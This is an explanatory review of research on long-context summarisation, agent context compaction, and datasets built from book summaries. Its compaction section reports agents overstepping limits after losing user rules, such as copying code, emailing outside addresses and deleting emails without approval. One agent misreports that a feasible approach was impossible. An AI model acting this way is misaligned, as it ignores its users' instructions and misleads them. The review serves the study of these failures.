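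A million-token window removes that problem, but a model may still make poor use of a very long text. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), Fu, Conde and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics. In each run, a model wrote five summaries of a book from its full text and five from memory. The same two models then compared each full-text summary with each summary from memory and judged which was more complete. Summaries from the full text usually won easily. But with at least some combinations of writer and judge, summaries from memory did better for some books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is close to 600,000 tokens long.

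A model can write a more complete summary of a book without the text than with it. The judges saw only the summaries, so they might have rewarded invented events. However, Fu and colleagues read some examples and generally agreed with the judgements. They did not test whether splitting these books would have worked better.

When a novel fits easily in a strong model's context window, there is now little reason to expect that splitting it will improve the final summary. For longer texts, a few large passages are probably better than many small ones, at least for incremental updating, as the results with Claude 2 suggest.

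The stronger argument for splitting a book is that it leaves a tree of summaries through which a reader can trace a doubtful sentence, while summarising the book in a single pass leaves only the final summary. Splitting also forces the model to write something about every part of the book. A later merge may still drop the middle chapters, but their summaries remain in the tree.

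## Agents that summarise their own history: which instructions are lost

Compaction removes an AI agent's working history, which contains the user's messages, the agent's replies and the results of its actions, such as the text of files it has opened. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Compaction Theory* that most widely used agents build each new summary from the previous one and the newer work. Compaction is therefore recursive, and it resembles incremental updating more than hierarchical merging. If one summary omits an instruction, later summaries can't restore it unless it comes up again in the newer work.

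Agents usually keep the full history in storage, so a program could summarise it from scratch each time. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes, which is too much for every request. The estimate is high because it assumes a very long summary. A 1,000-token summary would take about 15 seconds to write, but reading the history would still cost $8. Once the history is longer than the context window, the model also can't read it in one pass.

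An agent acts on the summary that replaces its history, and that history contains instructions as well as facts. Omissions can therefore affect what the agent does, whereas gaps in a summary of a novel only leave the reader less well informed. If a user said at the start of a session not to touch a certain folder, the summary may be the only place the agent can still find that rule.

### Rules missing from coding agents' summaries

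Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild programs that they could run but whose source code they could not see. The first message set three rules: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. After a compaction, these rules stayed in the agent's context only if the summary repeated them. The instructions for writing the summary mentioned "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

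Even so, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average. The tenth omitted 1.93, the 15th 2.41 and the 30th 2.65. The three models differed a great deal:

| Model | Rules missing from an average summary | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

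Salle and colleagues attribute the rise in dropped rules over a run to later summaries building on earlier ones that have already lost rules. Some of the rise probably also comes from a change in the mix of models. At the lowest compaction threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about five compactions per run across the study's benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 averaged 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex 28. The figures for the 15th and 30th summaries therefore mostly describe the two GPT models, which dropped more than one rule on average from the first compaction.

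An AI judge decided which rules each summary contained. A person labelled 110 of the summaries and mostly agreed with the judge. Where they differed, the judge was usually more lenient, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

Task scores hardly showed the problem, so a developer who looked only at them could conclude that compaction was harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with early compaction on the benchmark where agents reproduce research papers, but not on the program-rebuilding tasks. An agent's progress on these benchmarks is saved in files that it can reread, while the rules exist only in its context.

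Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. They used a model to extract 269 instructions that still applied when a compaction happened, then checked whether the next summary contained them. It kept 81%. The losses depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
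| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't change a certain file | 36.8% |

A second AI judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but it also found that features survived best. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. They checked each instruction against only one summary, so the 81% survival rate is weak evidence of how many instructions would survive a session with ten compactions.

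### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

Each simulated session in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) states a rule, continues with unrelated work and ends with a request that would break the rule. For example, a company forbids emails to outside addresses, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. Chen ran nine such scenarios three times with each of seven models.

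With the full history in view, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, models broke it 30% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received the rule acted against it 47% of the time, so a single compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. In a separate test, the violation rate rose to 78% after four rounds of compaction.

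An AI judge checked whether the summaries had kept the rule. Agents broke it in none of the 90 cases where the summaries had kept it and in 38% of the 315 cases where they had not. Some of these cases come from another part of the study, in which Chen planted text meant to influence the summary. But when three judges rechecked 81 compacted sessions, the rates were similar, at 0% and 40%.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, because the rules that summaries drop may also be the ones agents are more inclined to break. A test with GLM-5.1 is more convincing. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when he put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted history, so length was not the cause.

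The evidence from the program-rebuilding tasks is much weaker. Salle and colleagues caution that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why an agent started to cheat. Cheating could even cause the loss, if an agent that is already breaking a rule is less likely to include that rule in a summary.

The detailed results show that this caution applies mainly to Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. The two GPT models had 21 violating runs. Only one of these clearly had a violation that early, and in most of the others the first violation came after a summary that had dropped the rule. But these models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so the timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations.

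Salle and colleagues therefore set aside the runs with early violations and compared what happened after each summary. Before the next compaction, agents broke a dropped rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). In both comparisons, agents broke dropped instructions more often, as expected, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

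The gap between 38% and 0.6% arises mostly because Chen's sessions all end with a request to do the forbidden thing, whereas an agent rebuilding a program may work for hours with no particular reason to go online. A lost rule is dangerous mainly when something later in the session gives the agent a reason to break it.

### The summary's length, its writer and the place of the rule

Shorter summaries keep fewer rules. When Chen reduced the word limit on summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

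The model that writes the summary also matters. Chen had each of three models write summaries for itself and for the other two, with 15 sessions for each combination. The table shows how often the acting agent broke the rule.

| Writer of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The failures evidently depend on both the summariser and the agent, although Chen attributes them to the summariser alone. All three agents rarely broke the rule when GLM had written the summary, which is convincing evidence that the summariser matters. But when DeepSeek had written it, DeepSeek broke the rule 93% of the time and Claude 33%.

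A better summariser also improves task scores. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the same coding agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent's success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then jointly trained models to act and summarise, rewarding only task success, which raised success rates on two coding benchmarks by about five to seven points. But if a benchmark doesn't check whether the agent followed a rule, such training doesn't reward the model for keeping that rule in its summaries.

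Compaction did not weaken rules in the system message, the developer's standing instructions placed before a conversation, because the program left that message intact. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from the user, 45 when they came from the agent's stored memory and 33 when they came from a document returned by a tool.

The kind of rule made a similar difference. Violations rose by 50 points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models often refuse to break general norms even if nobody has mentioned them. Safety tests that use only these norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

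### Why one study found 17% survival and another 81%

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that only 17% of user constraints survived compaction. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs", and inserted each into the first user message of 150 long histories, 50 each from chats, tool use and research. They compacted the histories with several methods and checked whether the rule was still there.

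The methods explain part of the gap. The average includes two that don't write summaries, one of which keeps only the last five turns and so is very unlikely to keep a rule from the first message. Without these two, the average is about 23%. Most of the remaining summarisers were open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, while the real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

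The histories were also harder to summarise. Histories in the chat scenario joined about 128 separate conversations on related topics, so a rule from the first conversation had little to do with most of what followed. With the same summarisation instructions, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research sessions and 88% in sessions with many tool calls, but under 7% in the joined chats.

Most of the histories were about 100,000 tokens long, with the rule at the start, and the summaries were a few hundred tokens long. One summariser kept 36% of the rules placed at the start of tool-use histories and 80% of those placed at the end. When Wang and colleagues shortened these histories to 10,000 tokens, the summaries kept about 90% of the rules.

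The type of instruction explains only part of the difference between the two studies. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions specified features. Such instructions survive well, and Wang and colleagues had nothing comparable, but excluding them lowers the survival rate in the real sessions only from 81% to about 74%. Salle and colleagues also used a looser standard. They counted an instruction as kept if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it.

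Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them, so the use of artificial rules alone doesn't explain the gap between 17% and 81%. The models that wrote the summaries probably explain much of it, but nobody has run the same summariser on both sets of sessions, and neither figure should be treated as a general survival rate.

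### Copying rules back in after each compaction

The simplest remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. In Chen's version, the program stores each rule separately and copies it word for word into the agent's context after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and the method added about 47 tokens. The agents did not become overcautious, and carried out 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

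This only works if the program can recognise a rule and quote it. Wang and colleagues automated that step with a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting rule to a list, which the program attaches to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. When agents had to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, they chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% with the summary alone, which is little better than guessing.

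Asking the summariser to preserve every rule raised survival in the joined chats to at most 38%, while the separate list kept 90%. The test was fairly easy for the list, though, because each inserted rule began with a phrase meaning that it applied for the rest of the session, which people often leave out.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that restoring a rule may not be enough to make an agent follow it. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of those 30. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time.

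These 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries, so the exact rates are uncertain. Some summaries omitted the rule and also introduced errors. One described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions. Restoring the rule doesn't correct that kind of error, and it leaves the agent with two conflicting instructions.

### Removing entries that the history does not support

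Compaction summaries often contain plans and interpretations that the summarising model added. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined the summarisation instructions of 29 agent systems and found that 21 of them request decisions or next steps. They then checked 26,881 entries from one widely used summariser against the agent's tool results and the previous summary.

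| Section of the summary | Entries without support |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers, such as names and numbers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Tasks still to do | 67.7% |
| Requests from the user still to answer | 86.1% |

The AI judge erred towards finding no support, so these shares are upper limits. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on a particular entry in the summary. Tool results supported only four of those 29 entries. The most common problem was a changed instruction. One user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded the task as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

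Min and Chen remove such entries before the agent sees them. Their program splits a summary into entries, finds the tool results relevant to each, and has a judge model estimate the probability that the entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary. The program then deletes every entry rated below 50% and leaves the others unchanged. Across two benchmarks and two models, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

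In Min and Chen's checks, unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (about 91% versus 92%). Pruning unsupported entries therefore removes a lot of accurate text. In one task it removed a useful note about who should receive a message, and one of the two models then failed in two of three attempts.

The method is safe for these tasks mainly because the user's original instruction always stays visible. The judge doesn't count that instruction as a source, so it can delete summary entries that only restate it. But many real users add rules during a session, and without changes the program might delete those rules as unsupported when they remain only in the summary. Min and Chen note that earlier user messages would have to count as sources in such sessions, which they did not test.

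Pruning also can't restore anything that a summary left out. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute about 90% of compaction failures on their coding and web-browsing tasks to omissions. The rest involved added or altered content, as when an instruction to remove a function from one file became an instruction to remove it everywhere. Their system lets the agent continue with the full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the agent's next steps and has the summary corrected if those steps relied on something it left out. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. But the comparison covers only about two to four steps on average, so it would probably not catch the omission of a rule that becomes relevant an hour later.

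### Saving the full history to a file

Storing the complete history seems to solve the problem of omissions, because the agent can look up whatever the summary lacks. Salle and colleagues tried this with a program that saved all messages and tool results to a file before each compaction, and the summary included the file's location.

Giving agents the saved history did not improve their task scores. On the paper-reproduction benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents could already recover much of what they needed from their own project files, so the saved history added little. The comparison covered only scores, so it doesn't show whether the file would help an agent recover a rule.

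An agent will look up a missing rule only if it has some reason to search. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) make this point about compaction in general in *Wait...what was I doing?*. They designed a method that tells the agent what kinds of material have been removed. The method keeps all user messages and the agent's messages to the user word for word, removes tool results and private reasoning, and provides a tool for searching the full record.

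Woolford and Suzuki tested their compaction method on one real session. The agent had worked out how to do exactly what the user wanted, but had not yet built it. After an ordinary compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user the original approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki replayed the session 35 times with each of three compaction methods. With their method, the agent kept to its plan about twice as often as with a model-written summary or a popular alternative. Without compaction, it kept to its plan in all 15 runs.

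This is a single case, and it concerns a plan rather than a rule. However, keeping all user messages also keeps every rule the user has typed, without a model having to recognise which sentences are rules. In sessions where tool results make up most of the history, as they often do in coding, this would use relatively little space. It would help less in a long chat, where the user's messages can eventually fill the context window.

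## Turning books into structured records and training prompts

After compaction, an agent has to work from the summary, but someone building a dataset still has the source and can place the summary beside it. Zierstek and colleagues did this in LongPage, a dataset they made from public-domain books to train a model to write a whole book from a short request. Training such a model requires books paired with the requests and plans that might have led to them. Only the books exist, so the pipeline infers the requests and plans from them.

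Others had tried this on shorter texts. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) reconstructs the thinking that could have led to a good piece of writing. For *COIG-Writer* (2025), human annotators reconstructed a prompt and the reasoning behind existing Chinese articles. LongPage uses models to do all of this work for entire books.

### From scenes to a book record

The books come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. To divide a chapter into scenes, a model looks for changes in setting, time, point of view or the group of characters present. It treats these as guidance rather than fixed rules, since many scene changes have no visible break in the text. Once the boundaries have been checked, the program attaches the matching text and word count to each scene.

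The model then scores the scene for action, pacing and the other five features. For the first 300 books it does this several times, because its scores vary from run to run. The program averages the results and sets very low averages to zero. The model also uses the scores when it summarises the scene, so that it is more likely to mention details it might otherwise treat as secondary, such as a gradual rise in tension.

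The summaries are bullet points, usually 10 to 20 words long and never more than 45. Zierstek and colleagues wanted separate facts that later stages could regroup, rather than paragraphs that read well. But a list doesn't show how one fact led to another, so later stages have to recover those connections.

The model writes each chapter summary from the scene summaries, and most of the book record from the chapter records. This hierarchical merging loses details in the ways earlier sections described. The book's prose style is described in a separate profile of about 35 points, drawn from notes on each chapter, so style and plot don't have to share space in a summary.

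An invented scene shows what each field is for. In chapter 7 of a Victorian novel, Thomas Pell tells his sister Ruth over supper that their father left him the family shipyard. Ruth notices that the date on the will falls in a week when their father was too ill to write. Thomas has also given Ruth's usual chair to his clerk.

| Stage | What the record might contain | What the field is meant to keep |
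|---|---|---|
| Scene record | "The will at supper"; words 1,140 to 2,060 of the chapter; third person, seen through Ruth | The way back to the exact text, and whose view the reader gets |
| Scene scores | Dialogue 81, exposition 35, pacing 30, world building 12, action 10, romantic and erotic content 0 | Qualities that run through a scene without being events |
| Scene summary | Thomas tells Ruth that their father's will leaves the whole shipyard to him. Ruth notices that the will's date falls in a week when their father could not write. She hides her suspicion and decides to ask the doctor about their father's last illness. | Events, as separate facts |
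| Chapter summary | Ruth begins to suspect that the will is a forgery | The main development, in a form short enough for the book level |
| Chapter characters | Main: Ruth, Thomas. Mentioned: the doctor | Who is active at this point in the book |
| Chapter style | Long sentences, dry irony, few speech tags | The author's voice, which plot summaries drop |
| Story arc | The forged will: suspicion, the doctor's evidence, exposure | Developments that take many chapters |
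| Character roles | Thomas opposes Ruth; the doctor appears rarely but decides the outcome | Importance that the number of appearances would not show |
| Book preview | A title, a pitch of 90 to 130 words and seven tags, starting with "family drama" | What a reader can expect, without spoilers |

The book record also contains the rules of the story's world, profiles of the main and side characters, and a short abstract paragraph about the kind of story it is and how such stories tend to end.

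No bullet point mentions the chair, so it never reaches the higher levels. If Thomas slights Ruth in many chapters, the pattern can get lost, as the brother's resentment did in the earlier example, unless the model includes it when describing their relationship.

The last stage is writing the request. A model that writes thousands of requests without guidance tends to make them all alike, so the program first draws a random profile that sets the length, phrasing, layout, level of detail and number of mistakes. The model then writes a request that fits both the profile and the book. About 30% of requests are short and realistic, 60% are of medium length and 10% are long and structured. With a short, careless profile, the request for Ruth's story might be "victorian novel about a woman who thinks her brother forged there dads will, slow and tense".

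How much detail a prompt should give about the original text is a matter of judgement. *HSS-Synth* (2026) uses a template that lists the essential points, structure and approximate length, so that the generated text closely resembles the original. The annotators for *COIG-Writer* wanted prompts specific enough to lead towards the article while leaving the writer real choices. A vague prompt is closer to what people type, and it leaves more for the plan to supply.

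### A large model and a smaller one trained on its output

For the first 300 books, which were the library's most downloaded, Qwen3-32B did all the work and reasoned before each answer. Zierstek and colleagues then used its output to train the smaller Qwen3-14B to do the scene and chapter work without reasoning, which is much faster. For the other 5,700 books, the small model did this work and the large one wrote the book-level fields and the requests. This saves considerable time because the lower levels need many more calls. For example, a novel with 40 chapters of four scenes each needs 160 scene summaries but only one set of story arcs.

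The small model therefore wrote the lower levels for 95% of the books. If it misread Ruth's silence as agreement, the large model would probably repeat the mistake, because it works mostly from the chapter records. Zierstek and colleagues do not report comparing the two models' records or checking the records against the books, so the error rate is unknown.

### Reversing the records for training

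In training, the order is reversed. Each example is one long sequence that starts with the request, the preview and the plan for the book, followed by a plan for the first chapter and its original text. Each later chapter then has a plan, a breakdown into scenes and its original text. The first chapter comes early so that a user of the trained model can stop after a poor opening without generating the rest.

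The model learns to predict each token y from all the tokens before it. Training minimises

loss = − average of log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the average covers every token after the request. The request is only context, while the plan and the book are both things the model learns to write.

The first round of summarising dropped Ruth's chair, but the chair is still in the text of chapter 7 that the model learns to produce. When the records omit a detail, the model has less guidance, but the prose it trains on is unchanged. This is the main advantage of the reversal over training a model on summaries alone.

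However, a plan is about two thirds as long as its book, whereas all the summaries in the 2021 tree came to at most about a quarter of the book's length. Books make up 60% of the dataset's 649 million tokens, plans 39% and requests 0.2%. Since every token after the request counts equally in training, almost two fifths of what the model learns to imitate was written by other models.

Zierstek and colleagues started from Ministral 3 14B Base, a model without the usual training as an assistant. They cut off examples at 262,144 tokens, so about 257 of the longest books probably lost their endings. They kept training until the model's continuations became very predictable and consistent with the template, an approach they took from earlier work on open-ended writing. When the trained model writes, a program makes it produce the sections in the right order but doesn't restrict their content.

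### How the trained model writes

The evaluation used 360 new requests, 240 for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction. Most were for modern stories, to test whether planning learned from old books would carry over. Zierstek and colleagues don't trust AI models to tell good fiction from bad, so they had the model Gemma 4 31B only extract features from the opening of each first chapter, such as goals, obstacles and open questions. Fixed rules then determined whether the chapter passed each of seven tests. The last column gives the best result among three models with public weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

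| Test | Trained on LongPage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setup becomes a live problem | 34.4% | 18.9% | 22.8% | 43.7% |
| The same goal stays active | 31.4% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| A blocked goal triggers a response | 74.0% | 25.3% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| A mystery remains unresolved | 32.3% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| The initial situation is clear | 80.3% | 78.6% | 86.9% | 94.2% |
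| The viewpoint stays under control | 88.5% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Background information meets a need | 15.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 14.2% |

The trained model, which has 14 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It came first on only three tests when the open-weight models are included. Its simple average was 51%, compared with 49% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The rules are also narrow. Background information passes only if a character supplies it in dialogue, in the same paragraph as the need for it or the next one. An explanation of the shipyard's debts from the narrator would fail, even if it came at the right moment. The mystery test requires a follow-up question within two paragraphs. These tests measure how often openings contain certain patterns. Zierstek and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the chapters were good. They also give no scores for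 chapters by human novelists, so it isn't clear that a good novel would pass. I would want reader ratings and scores for human-written chapters before concluding that the model writes better fiction than its competitors.

### Whether it follows its own plan

Another set of scores measures how well each stage follows the one before it. The table converts these scores from a 1–7 scale to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%.

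| Step | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| From request to preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| From preview to book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| From book plan to first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

The result in the last row may look worse than it is, because one chapter can't carry out the plan for a whole book. When each chapter was compared with its own plan, the first scored 73% and the second 65%. Scores then drifted down to 51% for the last chapter evaluated, with some chapters as low as 37%. Zierstek and colleagues consider this too low for reliable book-length writing. They don't say who or what assigned the scores.

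The model uses its plan. While it writes a chapter, about half of its attention goes to earlier parts of the sequence, including the plan, although this doesn't guarantee that it follows the plan.

Two features of the training data may contribute to the problem, though nobody has tested either. The first is errors in the records. If a scene summary has Ruth confront Thomas but she stays silent in the book, the model learns from that example to ignore its plan. The second is a mismatch between training and use, much like the one in the 2021 experiment. The model trains on plans that describe finished books and on earlier chapters written by novelists, but in use it has to continue from its own plans and a growing number of its own chapters.

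The model also can't yet write complete books reliably at its full training length. Sufficiently long outputs eventually start repeating themselves and never recover.

### Whether the plans add anything

Zierstek and colleagues did not train a second model on the same novels without plans, so their results can't separate the effect of the plans from the effect of the novels. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, made this comparison using scientific papers.

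A model summarised each section of 1.8 million papers, then used the summaries to write a request and an overall plan for each paper. Before each section, it added a passage about what the section should achieve. The original sections stayed word for word, and the abstract came last. The additions increased the text from 30 billion tokens to about 60 billion.

Xu and colleagues then continued training Qwen2.5-7B on 50 billion tokens, 30 billion from these sequences and 20 billion from general web text. In the control, plain papers replaced the sequences. Both versions then received the same further training on writing tasks. GPT-5.5 gave the control an average score of 52.1 on four writing benchmarks, and gave the models trained with plans averages between 53.5 and 54.3. Two other AI judges found larger improvements. Scores clearly rose on three benchmarks and hardly changed on the fourth,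 which tests writing to a set length.

About half of each sequence is synthetic, so the models trained with plans were trained on only about half as much original text as the control. Their gain therefore can't come from more human writing. This is reasonable evidence that plans help, but the gain is modest, no people judged the writing, and each condition had only one training run.

The experiment is also relevant to using a small model to write the records. Xu and colleagues generated the plans with models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Plans from the smallest model led to the best average writing score, though those from the largest did better on one test of questions about papers. The writing averages differed by less than a point, so chance could explain their order, but the results show no sign that a small generator ruins the data.

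### Keeping a book in one piece

LongPage keeps each book in a single training sequence. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, tested whether this kind of structure helps by itself, using 686,000 model-written textbooks. For each subject, their pipeline gathers passages from a large text collection and groups them by topic. One model plans a table of contents, and another writes each section from about ten passages.

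They trained the same model five times on 200 billion tokens, and changed only the 8% that came from books.

| Book part of the training data | Average score on 28 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Whole generated textbooks | 55.90 |
| The same textbooks, with each section as a separate document | 54.88 |
| Sections from different textbooks, joined to match the original lengths | 54.89 |
| Source passages rewritten one at a time | 54.73 |
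| The original books in the training mix | 54.81 |

The first two rows contain exactly the same words. Keeping the sections in one document lets the model look back at section 2 while it learns to predict section 3, which it can't do when they are separate documents. This improved the result by about one point. The third row shows that length alone gives no benefit.

The third row joins sections from different books, which removes the shared subject as well as the sequence, so it can't show the effect of order alone. To isolate order, researchers would have to shuffle the sections within each textbook. If the shuffled books did as well as the originals, the benefit would come from having related material in one document.

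Tao and colleagues found the same ranking with Llama 3 8B, where whole textbooks scored 40.96, joined sections 40.10 and the original books about 39.45. For the main model, the 95% interval for the gain over separate sections is 0.45 to 1.69 points. That interval reflects the choice of benchmarks but not the variation between training runs, which is unknown because each condition was trained only once. The score on one maths benchmark rose by 6.4 points, and without that benchmark the average gain would be about 0.8 points.

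These results give some support to LongPage's use of whole books, but the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, not fiction. A smaller comparison by Tao and colleagues is closer to LongPage's use of plans. When a model wrote a whole textbook at once, with no table of contents or sources, an AI judge gave it 6.1 out of 10, compared with 9.4 for the full pipeline, and the book was only about a quarter as long as the pipeline's. With the table of contents but no sources, the score was 9.2, so most of the improvement seems to come from planning the book and writing it section by section.

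### Deception in fiction and honesty in assistants

In the invented scene, Thomas may be lying to Ruth, and Ruth hides what she has noticed. A novelist has to sustain both the doubt and the concealment for chapters. Zierstek and colleagues argue that assistants are poor at this because their training rewards truthful, direct and helpful answers. Such models tend to explain characters' motives, resolve conflicts too early and add moral commentary. The team therefore started from a base model, which has less of this behaviour to overwrite.

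The results of the mystery test fit their argument, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both passed it less than 8% of the time. But the two models differed a lot on other tests, such as the one for how they respond to a blocked goal, so assistant training in general can't explain all the results.

It is unclear what else a model learns from thousands of books in which people deceive each other, and this matters for alignment. An honest assistant can write a convincing villain on request, since writing a character who lies is different from lying to a user. Every LongPage example starts with a request for a book, which may help a model distinguish the two. But the dataset contains no ordinary questions with honest answers, and Zierstek and colleagues did not test the model's honesty after training.

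Earlier research cited in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to run such a test. Training a model on one narrow task, writing insecure code, led it to misbehave in unrelated areas. Liu and colleagues found a different side effect when they trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on a task very close to LongPage's, expanding plot summaries into passages of 300 to 500 words. The models then reproduced large parts of copyrighted books that were not in this training set, up to 85–90% of some of them.

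That figure counts every match of at least five words across 100 attempts at each passage, and most of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten. Still, the longest run exceeded 460 words, and GPT-4o averaged only about 7% before this training. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, led the models to reproduce about as much of a copyrighted book as training on a living author's work did, while training on synthetic stories led them to reproduce little. The LongPage model is probably much smaller than these three, and smaller models memorise less, so it may reproduce less.

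A developer adding such data to an assistant's training could use the records to choose what to include. The seven scores make it easy to leave out scenes with erotic content. None of the scores measures deception, so finding every scene like Thomas and Ruth's supper would take a new field and another pass through the books.

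## Claims, questions and alignment examples built from compressed documents

In LongPage, the summaries are part of what the model learns to write. Developers can also use summaries to prepare training data without showing them to the model being trained. One model summarises a long document and writes questions or claims from the summary. The model being trained then has to answer the questions or assess the claims using the full document.

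People wrote questions from summaries before language models could. The annotators for NarrativeQA, the question set used in the 2021 experiment, saw only plot summaries because working from the full stories was impractical. According to *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017), this also made them less likely to ask questions that a single passage could answer.

### True and false claims about novels

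Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025), in *CLIPPER*, automated the method to train models to judge whether a claim about a novel is true. They used 479 public-domain books with an average length of about 90,000 tokens:

1. GPT-4o reads the whole book and writes a summary, which averages 618 tokens.
2. Claude outlines each chapter, giving a one-sentence synopsis, up to seven major events and a list of characters. A book's outlines average 8,745 tokens in total, about a tenth of its length.
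3. Claude picks two or three related events from the outlines and combines them into a one-sentence claim. It then changes one detail to make a false version, and explains both with references to chapters.
4. The models remove duplicates (59.4% of the claims) and claims that the outlines don't support (2.4%).

This left about 19,000 claims. The model being trained receives the full book and a claim, and learns to produce the explanation and the verdict. The pipeline uses only one round of summarising, because GPT-4o writes the book summary from the book itself rather than from the outlines.

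Pham and colleagues compared these claims with ones that Claude wrote directly from the full text. Someone who knew the books checked a sample from each set.

| Problem | Written from the full book (52 claims) | Written from outlines and summary (66 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or true/false pair is invalid | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Explanation cites the wrong chapters | 28.9% | 4.6% |
| Claim quotes the book or names a chapter, which makes it too easy | 15.4% | 0% |
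| Duplicate of another claim | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| No problem | 26.9% | 83.3% |

Working from outlines made the claims much cleaner, mainly by helping Claude cite the right chapters and avoid repeating itself. It hardly improved accuracy, as the samples written with and without outlines each contained six invalid claims. Outlines also reduced the cost per claim from about seven cents to five.

The next table shows the trained models' accuracy. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both the true and the false version correctly, so random guessing scores 25% and calling everything true scores zero. NoCha is a separate test whose claims about recent novels were written by people who had read the books.

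| Model | Claims from the same pipeline, before and after | NoCha, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 76.0% | 16.5% → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.0% → 73.9% | 24.1% → 32.4% |
| ProLong 8B | 34.5% → 75.0% | 16.9% → 32.3% |

The models improved on both tests but still scored only about seven points above random guessing on NoCha. Pham and colleagues think this is because readers' claims often depend on small details that the outlines omit. An event missing from the outlines can't appear in a training claim, so the trained model gets no practice finding events that the summariser overlooks.

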